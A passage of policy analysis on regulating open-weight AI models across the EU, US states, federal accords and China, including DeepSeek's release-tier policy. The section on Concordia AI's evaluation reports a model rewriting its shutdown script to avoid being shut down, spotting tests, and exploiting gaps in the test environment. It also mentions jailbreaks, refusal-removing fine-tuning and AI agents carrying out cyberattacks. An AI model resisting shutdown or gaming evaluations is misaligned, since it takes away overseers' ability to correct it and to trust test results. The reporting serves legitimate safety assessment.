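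The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

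Nobody has publicly confirmed that a publisher of open weights received one of the August requests. The Commission did not name the recipients and called the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

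Some recipients nevertheless probably publish weights. In early August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 public summaries of training data and about 20 models that lacked a required summary. The Commission was writing to companies that had not published these summaries, and some of the recipients were in Asia, where most leading publishers of weights are based. The AI Office has also been watching DeepSeek closely because of concerns that include misuse and military applications, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. This does not prove that DeepSeek received a request, since the Asian recipients could all have been companies that keep their models closed.

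In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems had carried out cyberattacks, according to the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss weights, so one publisher of open weights has received a request, but the incidents involved systems that the companies were running themselves.

The August safety questions also fit closed models better, because a developer that publishes its weights does not need to protect them from theft and can monitor little of their use. Virkkunen did not mention any question about how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning.

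### How far EU enforcement extends abroad

If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company. The Commission can easily collect the fine if the company has assets in the EU. If all the company's assets are in China, the Commission would need help from Chinese courts, and courts rarely collect another government's administrative fines.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators in several countries dealt with the company. The study found that DeepSeek accommodated European regulators reluctantly, partly because they had less leverage over it, but eventually took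 meaningful steps to fix the problems.

The Italian order concerned DeepSeek's own service, where the company received people's data. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run them, so even a successful ban on the service would not have affected private copies.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* suggests that the duty under EU privacy law to appoint a representative in Europe is one useful tool. The AI Act places a similar duty on foreign providers but exempts qualifying open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. A representative has to deal with the authorities on the provider's behalf. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the law has to end the arrangement and tell the authorities why, as Friedl (2025) explains for high-risk systems. This gives the AI Office a contact and perhaps an early warning, but a representative can't change a model or remove it from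 the internet.

Some Chinese companies may already be preparing to comply. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, lists MiniMax, a Chinese company that publishes weights, as a customer in its advertisement *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act*. The advertisement does not specify which service MiniMax buys.

EU supervisors' reach over a company probably depends more on its European business than on its address. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud division and is building Qwen models into its industrial software. Alibaba would risk losing customers like Siemens if the AI Office restricted those models. A company that earns nothing in Europe and only posts free weights has much less to lose. Such a company could also forbid use of its model in the EU, and any company that then built the model into an EU product would become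 the provider instead.

### What a recall can do after publication

In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with particular incidents. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI could switch off.

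The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not separately for models. Withdrawal is meant to stop further supply of a system, while recall is meant to get it back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it.

If the AI Office ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro and Moonshot complied, the company could close its hosted service to Europeans, take down the official files and tell its business customers to stop using the model. A European bank would probably stop, because using a recalled model would alarm its supervisors and insurers. A hosting company with a European office might also stop offering it. But the order would be addressed to Moonshot, so it would not require anyone else to delete a private copy. A recall would therefore remove the model from most legitimate businesses but not from people who want to misuse it.

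Restricting a model before its weights are released would be far more effective. Kimi K3 launched as a hosted service 11 days before the deadline for releasing its weights. An order in that period could have stopped or delayed the official release, if Moonshot had obeyed it. But 11 days is very little time to request information, test the model and hold a dialogue, and the Code expects far more time than that for most evaluations alone. To act in time, the AI Office would need to start before the launch, which it can do only if the developer tells it about the model in advance.

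### California's SB 53

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model and uses that much compute on it is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

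A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, but the law sets no such penalties for smaller ones.

Publishing weights counts as releasing a model under California's SB 53, which covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. Whether the law applies to a given open-weight model depends on the compute used to train it. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of California's threshold. OpenAI is a frontier developer because of its larger models, but the release of gpt-oss would not have required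 a report even if the law had been in force.

California counts later training towards a model's total compute. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and other further training, the model passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute, or intend to. If one company does the pretraining and publishes the weights, and a second company does the further training, the final model has still taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has reached the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither is then a frontier developer.

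The same rule exempts a small modifier who starts with a model already above the threshold. Someone who fine-tunes away the model's refusals may well have produced another frontier model, but they have used a negligible part of the compute. To become a frontier developer, a modifier would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $170 million in rented H100 chips at $3 per chip-hour. Under the EU's one-third test, a modifier of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would become a provider at a tenth of that cost.

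The definition is not limited to American companies, so it could cover a foreign publisher, but the high threshold probably excludes most of them. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, several times what developers of open models have typically reported. If a Chinese publisher crossed the threshold, California, like the EU, would have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company without local assets. California can more easily reach OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco and which the state sued in November over the Hugging Face attack.

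### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. Its duties are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended law uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue and treats later training in much the same way, so it does not cover small modifiers either. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

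The version of the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Rules based on training compute tend not to cover such models. Later amendments replaced most of the bill's definitions with California's.

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act does not exempt foreign companies. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A Chinese model that New Yorkers used could be covered if it were large enough, but the state would again have to find a way to make its publisher comply.

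Federal action could also make both state laws unenforceable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and Congress could pass a statute that overrides them.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mostly on agreements with companies. In July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

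On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which are all on the list, have released open-weight models. Meta accepted these deadlines although it had refused the EU's Code. The six companies on the list do not include Amazon, which published Ergo two days before the announcement, or any Chinese company.

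The accord binds only companies that sign it, so someone who modifies a model without signing has no duties under it, however much compute they use. Even a signatory that breaks its promise may face little more than public embarrassment, though the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. An outside auditor could make a breach easier to notice. Audits should be most useful for dangers inside the company, such as a model escaping from a badly designed test, and least useful for what people do with weights the company has already published.

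American officials are also considering how to reach the businesses that use foreign models, since they cannot easily reach the publishers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. The Trump administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, without further restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A supervisor could learn from such disclosures which hospitals or banks depend on a model with a newly discovered fault, but not who is using the same model to attack them.

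### Who is covered and who is reachable

The table applies these rules to five kinds of actor. "Domestic" means based in the EU for the EU column and in the United States for the others. The foreign publisher is a company like Moonshot, based outside both, and the commercial modifier is an ordinary local business. "Reachable only" means the authorities could find the company and enforce a duty if it had one.

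| Actor | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developer | Covered and reachable | Covered and reachable | Covered and reachable | Covered and reachable if it signed |
| Domestic publisher of weights | Covered and reachable | Covered and reachable above 10^26 FLOP, otherwise reachable only | Same as California | Covered and reachable if it signed, otherwise reachable only |
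| Foreign publisher of weights | Covered, but reachable mainly through its EU business | Covered only above 10^26 FLOP, otherwise neither | Same as California | Neither |
| Commercial modifier | Reachable only, unless it passes the one-third test | Reachable only | Reachable only | Reachable only |
| Anonymous modifier | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The EU column hides a difference between publishers, because only those with systemic-risk models have to consider whether people will remove the model's refusals.

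Legislators could cover commercial modifiers fairly easily, for instance by requiring a company that sells a fine-tuned model to repeat some basic safety tests. The company has a name, customers and a bank account, so a supervisor could enforce the rule. But the rule might not prevent enough harm to justify the cost, since most such companies make harmless changes and modifiers with bad intentions can work anonymously.

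A new duty would do little about anonymous modifiers. Criminal law already forbids them to steal data or attack a hospital, but the police have to identify them to enforce it. In the attacks on South Korean banks, CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese. Someone who alters a model at home and never uploads it leaves even less evidence.

Premise 5 is therefore right about nearly all modifiers, for different reasons. But it mentions only modifiers, and the foreign publisher in the table is an original developer. The best reply to the argument from open weights was that supervisors can still control the decision to publish, because so few companies train strong models. The EU has legal authority over the four leading Chinese publishers but limited leverage, and the American rules mostly do not apply to them. Whether anyone supervises their decisions to publish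 depends largely on the Chinese government.

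## China's open-weight developers and their supervision

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish most of the strongest downloadable models, and only the Chinese government could readily order all four to stop. If the government supervised their decisions to publish, a few supervised firms would still control most of what everyone else can modify, so the main reply to the argument from open weights would hold. So far, Chinese law has largely left these decisions to the companies. DeepSeek published its own rules for deciding whether to publish models on 3 December 2026, but a Chinese news site reported that they were no longer on the company's website by the next day.

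China's developers owe their position partly to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Many of them began by building on Llama after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. A little over two years later, DeepSeek released its R1 model and surprised investors around the world. A supervisor watching only the leading American firms in 2023 would have missed that the next publishers of strong models were emerging in China.

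### What Chinese law requires before a release

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

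By April 2025, the official registry listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms that had gone through this process, with 250 to 300 more added each month. These figures come second-hand, from a summary of a paper on Chinese AI regulation carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The summary also says that officials give rejected applicants little explanation, and that the wording on who must file is vague enough to leave small research teams and open-source developers unsure what their exemptions cover.

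On the most natural reading, these duties apply to services rather than to model weights. DeepSeek has to comply when it runs a chatbot for people in China, but not when it uploads the same model to Hugging Face, because that isn't offering the Chinese public a service. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model takes on the duties itself. All four leading publishers also run hosted services, so the authorities probably see most of their models in some form. But the rules are most developed on political censorship and monitoring, so a model could satisfy them and still help someone hack into a bank.

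China's most influential AI standards body addressed open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework as a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models, among other developments. It covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes a scheme for grading risks. The framework is a good indication of what technical experts and policy advisers in China worry about, but it is not legally binding.

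On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The drafters could include the publication of weights in those standards.

### Xi Jinping's speech and the debate over a crackdown

In early July 2026, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models, some analysts expected Beijing to intervene. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" (Shen, 2026). Witzke thought that as open-weight models approached the cyber and biological risks of Claude Mythos, Beijing might find them too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

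On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The first of his four views on the international development of AI was about openness and common benefit. In the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended the speech by urging better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the line about open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that they ignored the rest of the speech.

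Webster also points out that the phrase "open source and openness" appeared in China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, and referred broadly to sharing technology. The 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. This conclusion is more convincing than either prediction, since parts of the speech support each.

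Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Webster therefore infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that someone in government assessed those models, and they could also have been released without any assessment.

China also gains a good deal from open releases. They put Chinese technology into companies' software worldwide and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They help startups attract investors and staff, and they undercut American competitors' high prices. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computers to run the models, an incentive that would weaken if the companies could get more chips.

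Webster doubts the common suggestion that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents organise. Anyone trying to reach a large audience online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, so downloaded copies include them.

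Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Kimi K3's weak hacking results were somewhat reassuring in August, but Moonshot has since published the much stronger K3.1 Pro, and Beijing has not visibly objected.

A trigger of this kind would protect China first. The attackers who used DeepSeek's models against South Korean banks harmed people outside China. A government that weighs such harm against the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models may reasonably decide that its own interests favor letting the releases continue. Even a strict supervisor in Beijing might therefore leave a bank in Seoul or a hospital in London exposed to attack.

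### When DeepSeek would withhold a model's weights

DeepSeek calls its 12-page policy summary an internal framework for assessing and managing systemic risk, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a short report in a Chinese business daily. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar list but adds radiological and nuclear weapons.

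DeepSeek has recommitted to open weights, citing their benefits for research, transparency and privacy. It treats hosted services and downloadable weights as separate channels. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each channel needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for release as a download.

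In each risk area, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level, 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* for the Beijing News. If DeepSeek intends to publish the weights, it must repeat the tests with the service's filters switched off.

The company then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi.

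| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
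| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek assigns a tier in each area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. For example, a new model might score 70 on hacking, where the best downloadable model scores 60 and the best closed one 80, and 40 on biology, where the best downloadable model scores 50. The model would be L2 for hacking and L1 for biology. Publication would need the committee's approval because of the hacking result, which a single average could have hidden.

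A red-line analysis estimates how close a model comes to an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek bases its analysis on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the framework supplies five red lines, and the analysis considers where people would run the model, who might misuse it and what it would let them do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

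DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that release them, but both groups report to the same company, and no outsider has a vote or a veto.

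Outsiders would learn the result mainly from the model card, the document that accompanies each release. DeepSeek promises to use the card to confirm that it has completed the evaluation, list the risk areas, summarise the results and give its reasons for publishing. ChinaTechNews notes that it does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so two careful committees could look at the same results and disagree about whether the margin was large enough.

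After releasing a model, DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about it and accept complaints. According to 程, DeepSeek also counts its licence and terms of use among its safeguards. These add very little protection, because DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change what they download for any purpose.

On 4 December, the news site Guancha (观察者网) found that the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and published images of the page from both days. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error or changed its mind. Copies still circulate because users had already saved the file, but it is uncertain whether DeepSeek still considers itself bound by the summary.

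### A threshold that moves with the market

One weakness of the tiers is that they measure each model against its competitors. If another company publishes a model that scores 72 on hacking, DeepSeek's model, which scores 70, drops from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. DeepSeek could then publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The release might add little danger by then, but the most permissive publisher would have set the standard for everyone else.

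DeepSeek's rules partly account for cumulative risk, which few developers' rules mention. Its risk estimates must record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to danger, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. But DeepSeek would need a fixed baseline to measure cumulative risk, and the tiers that trigger the strictest checks do not have one.

The L3 rule drew most of the press attention but may seldom apply. Downloadable models have trailed closed ones by several months, so even a record-breaking open model would normally be classed as L2. DeepSeek would reach L3 only if it caught up with the leading closed models in one of the four areas. The committee's approval of L2 models will therefore probably matter more than the safety margin for L3.

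Models below both thresholds can also do harm. The DeepSeek Flash models that attackers favoured in 2026 could well be L1 for hacking. Ability alone determines a model's tier, although DeepSeek recognises that risk also depends on the model's tendencies and surroundings, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai.

### What an outside evaluator found

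A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek's large model. DeepSeek paid for the work. According to the assessment, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review or block the findings.

Concordia AI tested the model with and without safeguards outside its weights and compared the results with those of DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas tested (counting chemistry and biology separately), the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help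 with laboratory troubleshooting.

In a test that gave the model a chance to avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its refusals, and adapted them as it went. These attacks lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In at least one area, they seem to have recovered less than half of the loss.

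The shutdown figures need some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, which may have changed its behaviour. The model also tended to look up answers or exploit gaps in the testing environment instead of solving problems as expected. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar behaviour in October, when a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

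Concordia AI ran its tests through an API, so its results without guardrails apply only to unaltered weights. A modifier could also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek's own test without filters, as the Chinese press describes it, did not cover this kind of training either. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were more demanding because they included hostile fine-tuning.

On DeepSeek's scale, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently have been L1 in every area, and the company could have published it after ordinary evaluation. The tiers barely reflect Concordia AI's main warning, that a model with weaker dangerous abilities does not necessarily pose less risk once people use it, especially when its weights are public.

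Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, accepted payment from DeepSeek for the evaluation, and wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, and the unflattering findings count in its favour. But if one organisation does this much of the checking, an error in its methods could affect several companies at once.

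### What the other Chinese companies have published

DeepSeek used to disclose much less. In September 2025, the technology news outlet DIGITIMES relayed a report that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without releasing its scope or timing. Experts told the outlet that Beijing's vigilance about AI made Chinese firms discreet, because they feared damaging market confidence. American companies, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help raise money.

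Of the other three developers, Z.ai has the longest public record. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI. Those commitments encouraged companies to identify red lines for dangerous abilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Z.ai later worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open-weight models and gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews repeats a description of DeepSeek's policy as China's first for open-weight releases, which is fair only if "policy" means a company's rules for its own models.

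Moonshot and Alibaba have concentrated on reducing their models' hacking ability. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would also reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such promises are easier to test than a committee's judgement, because anyone can download the weights and measure what the model can do. UK AISI's results for K3.1 Pro show why such testing is needed.

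### Supervision in a second country, or promises outsiders can't enforce

China is arguably rebuilding supervision that focuses on a few firms. It has few leading publishers, the government can stop any of them, and at least one has written down thresholds, tests and a decision procedure. Western supervision also relies heavily on rules that companies write for themselves. Signatories of the EU's Code decide how much risk they will accept, and California requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. A Chinese law could do much the same by making policies like DeepSeek's compulsory and giving an agency the right to inspect the records.

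For now, DeepSeek's policy amounts to a promise, because it names no outside body that could punish a breach. California, by contrast, can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, who would have to withhold a model while competitors released theirs. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The summary disappeared after a day, which gives that doubt some weight, whatever the reason.

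The promise could still help foreign supervisors. If DeepSeek documents a safety margin before publishing an L3 model, the EU's AI Office will know which record to request, though it may struggle to compel DeepSeek to provide it. The Chinese government has much more leverage but can use it privately, so outsiders may never learn whether officials approved a release or were never consulted.

The next DeepSeek model that beats every downloadable rival in one of the four areas will be a good test, because its model card should contain the promised statement and independent researchers can repeat the tests without filters. A decision to withhold weights would be much harder to verify, because outsiders would see only a hosted model with no download, as they do when a company keeps a model closed to make money.

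## Other points of control, and the dispute over using them

A supervisor who can't find a modifier can still act through others, such as the developer that publishes a model, the websites that host it and the companies that supply the chips. The decision to publish is the strongest point of control because it affects every copy, but one capable developer that publishes anyway can undo most of what the others achieve by holding back. Protecting the targets of an attack works whichever model the attacker uses, though it works better against hacking than against biological weapons.

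| Point of control | Whom it reaches | What defeats it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | Everyone who would have downloaded the model | Another publisher with a similar model | Later access, or none |
| Hosting websites | People who want an easy download | Private copies and other websites | Fewer tools for researchers and investigators |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | People who run the largest models | Smaller models, compression, stolen accounts | Identity checks and less privacy |
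| Export controls | Foreign developers that need chips, and foreign users of unpublished models | Publication, smuggling, more efficient training | Sudden loss of access |
| Criminal law and liability | People and firms that the authorities can identify | Anonymity | Legal costs |
| Protection of targets | Attackers using any model | Slow repairs, suppliers that don't check orders | Spending by every possible target |

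### The decision to publish

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer makes a model more open only as it gathers evidence that doing so is safe. No common standard yet defines what evidence is enough. They want government AI safety institutes to set thresholds and document test methods, and they point to the "safety case" developed at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case consists of a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two.

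For an open-weight model, the claim should cover the worst derived model that people could foreseeably make. A developer might claim that a skilled team with $1 million could not turn its model into a better source of help with biological weapons than anything people can already download. To support this, the developer would try to do it itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It would have to show that its attempt was at least as good as an attacker's and left a margin for better training methods. If the claim fails, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, try to remove the ability, or wait until defenders are ready.

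Some companies have held models back. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in mid-2025, citing safety concerns, and released it that August. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that put a Meta model in a high-risk category before safeguards and found it unsuitable for open release in its current form. These decisions were voluntary, and both companies have other ways to make money. Delay is harder for a company that relies on free weights to attract customers and investors.

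A compulsory version might face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing scheme. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a licensing office would probably need short deadlines and clear criteria, and a developer refused a license would need quick access to a court. Short deadlines would make it hard to test thoroughly what modifiers could do.

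Delay also affects people who build on published models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects based wholly or partly on Mistral's weights, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. Such projects can often start from an older or weaker model, so a rule covering only the most capable releases would leave them most of what they need.

### When one publisher declines

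Raschka estimates that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If only Moonshot had withheld its model, the best downloadable model would have been at most 84 days further behind, and less if another company's model fell between the two. If every company except Moonshot had withheld its models, the lag would still have been 93 days. So if one company keeps publishing, the others' restraint sets back the best downloadable model only by however far that company's model trails the best one they withhold.

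*What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article, reports that five competitors still offered alternatives after Meta stopped publishing its strongest models. The article welcomes this because no single company can end the supply by changing its strategy. For a supervisor, this is a problem because persuading one company achieves little.

Özcan and colleagues give the example of 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or similar weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an update of R1 that beat Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. The example is weaker than it looks, because a high general score doesn't show that R1 was equally helpful with weapons, and Anthropic would not have published Opus 4's weights anyway.

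Supervising the decision to publish still has two advantages. First, if most companies stop publishing, the one that continues has fewer models and methods to copy. Second, few parties must agree. Of the six companies that publish the leading open-weight models, four are Chinese, one is American and one is French, so China, the United States and the EU could cover all six. New publishers could emerge elsewhere, as China's did after 2023, but training a model near the frontier would take them time and a lot of money.

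Such an agreement looks less far-fetched than it did. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Hedlin thinks the two countries would find it easier to agree on rules for open weights if both published frontier models, because each would then give up something comparable. Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

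### Websites that host weights

A website such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, label it or require a record of the models it was derived from. Removal mostly stops people who would not search hard for another copy.

Better records would help careful users more. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card and 376 had some safety information. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, for example that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested the model. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

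A website that hosts models could check which model an upload was derived from by comparing its weights with those of known models, instead of relying on the uploader's word. It could then send a fixed set of dangerous requests to the most popular derived models and publish the results. A hospital choosing between two medical models would see that one had stopped refusing such requests after fine-tuning. Attackers could use the same results to choose which model to download, so the website would also need a policy for models that fail.

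Removing all of these models would hinder legitimate security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would analyse malicious code. A website could instead offer such models only to people who verify their identity. This would preserve most legitimate research and leave a record for the police, but anyone with a verified account could repost the files elsewhere.

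### Cloud companies and chip makers

Running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips. Few people can buy that many, but renting them costs $54 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. A rental company has the customer's payment details and can close the account.

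Companies that run open-weight models for others have even more control. They can filter requests and watch for attacks much as a closed developer does, so they gain part of the control that the original developer loses by publishing the model. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that American policy focuses too much on denying chips to rivals and too little on cloud services, identity systems, monitoring tools and security controls.

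Governments have done little to turn this into a duty. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rules never took effect. They would have missed most modifiers, because a company that rents out bare machines can't easily tell what a customer is doing with them, and a few minutes of training to remove refusals looks like any other small job.

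People can avoid this control by running smaller models on their own hardware. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. Gomes also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If small models continue to match frontier models within about a year, as Epoch AI found in 2025, checks by cloud companies will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long.

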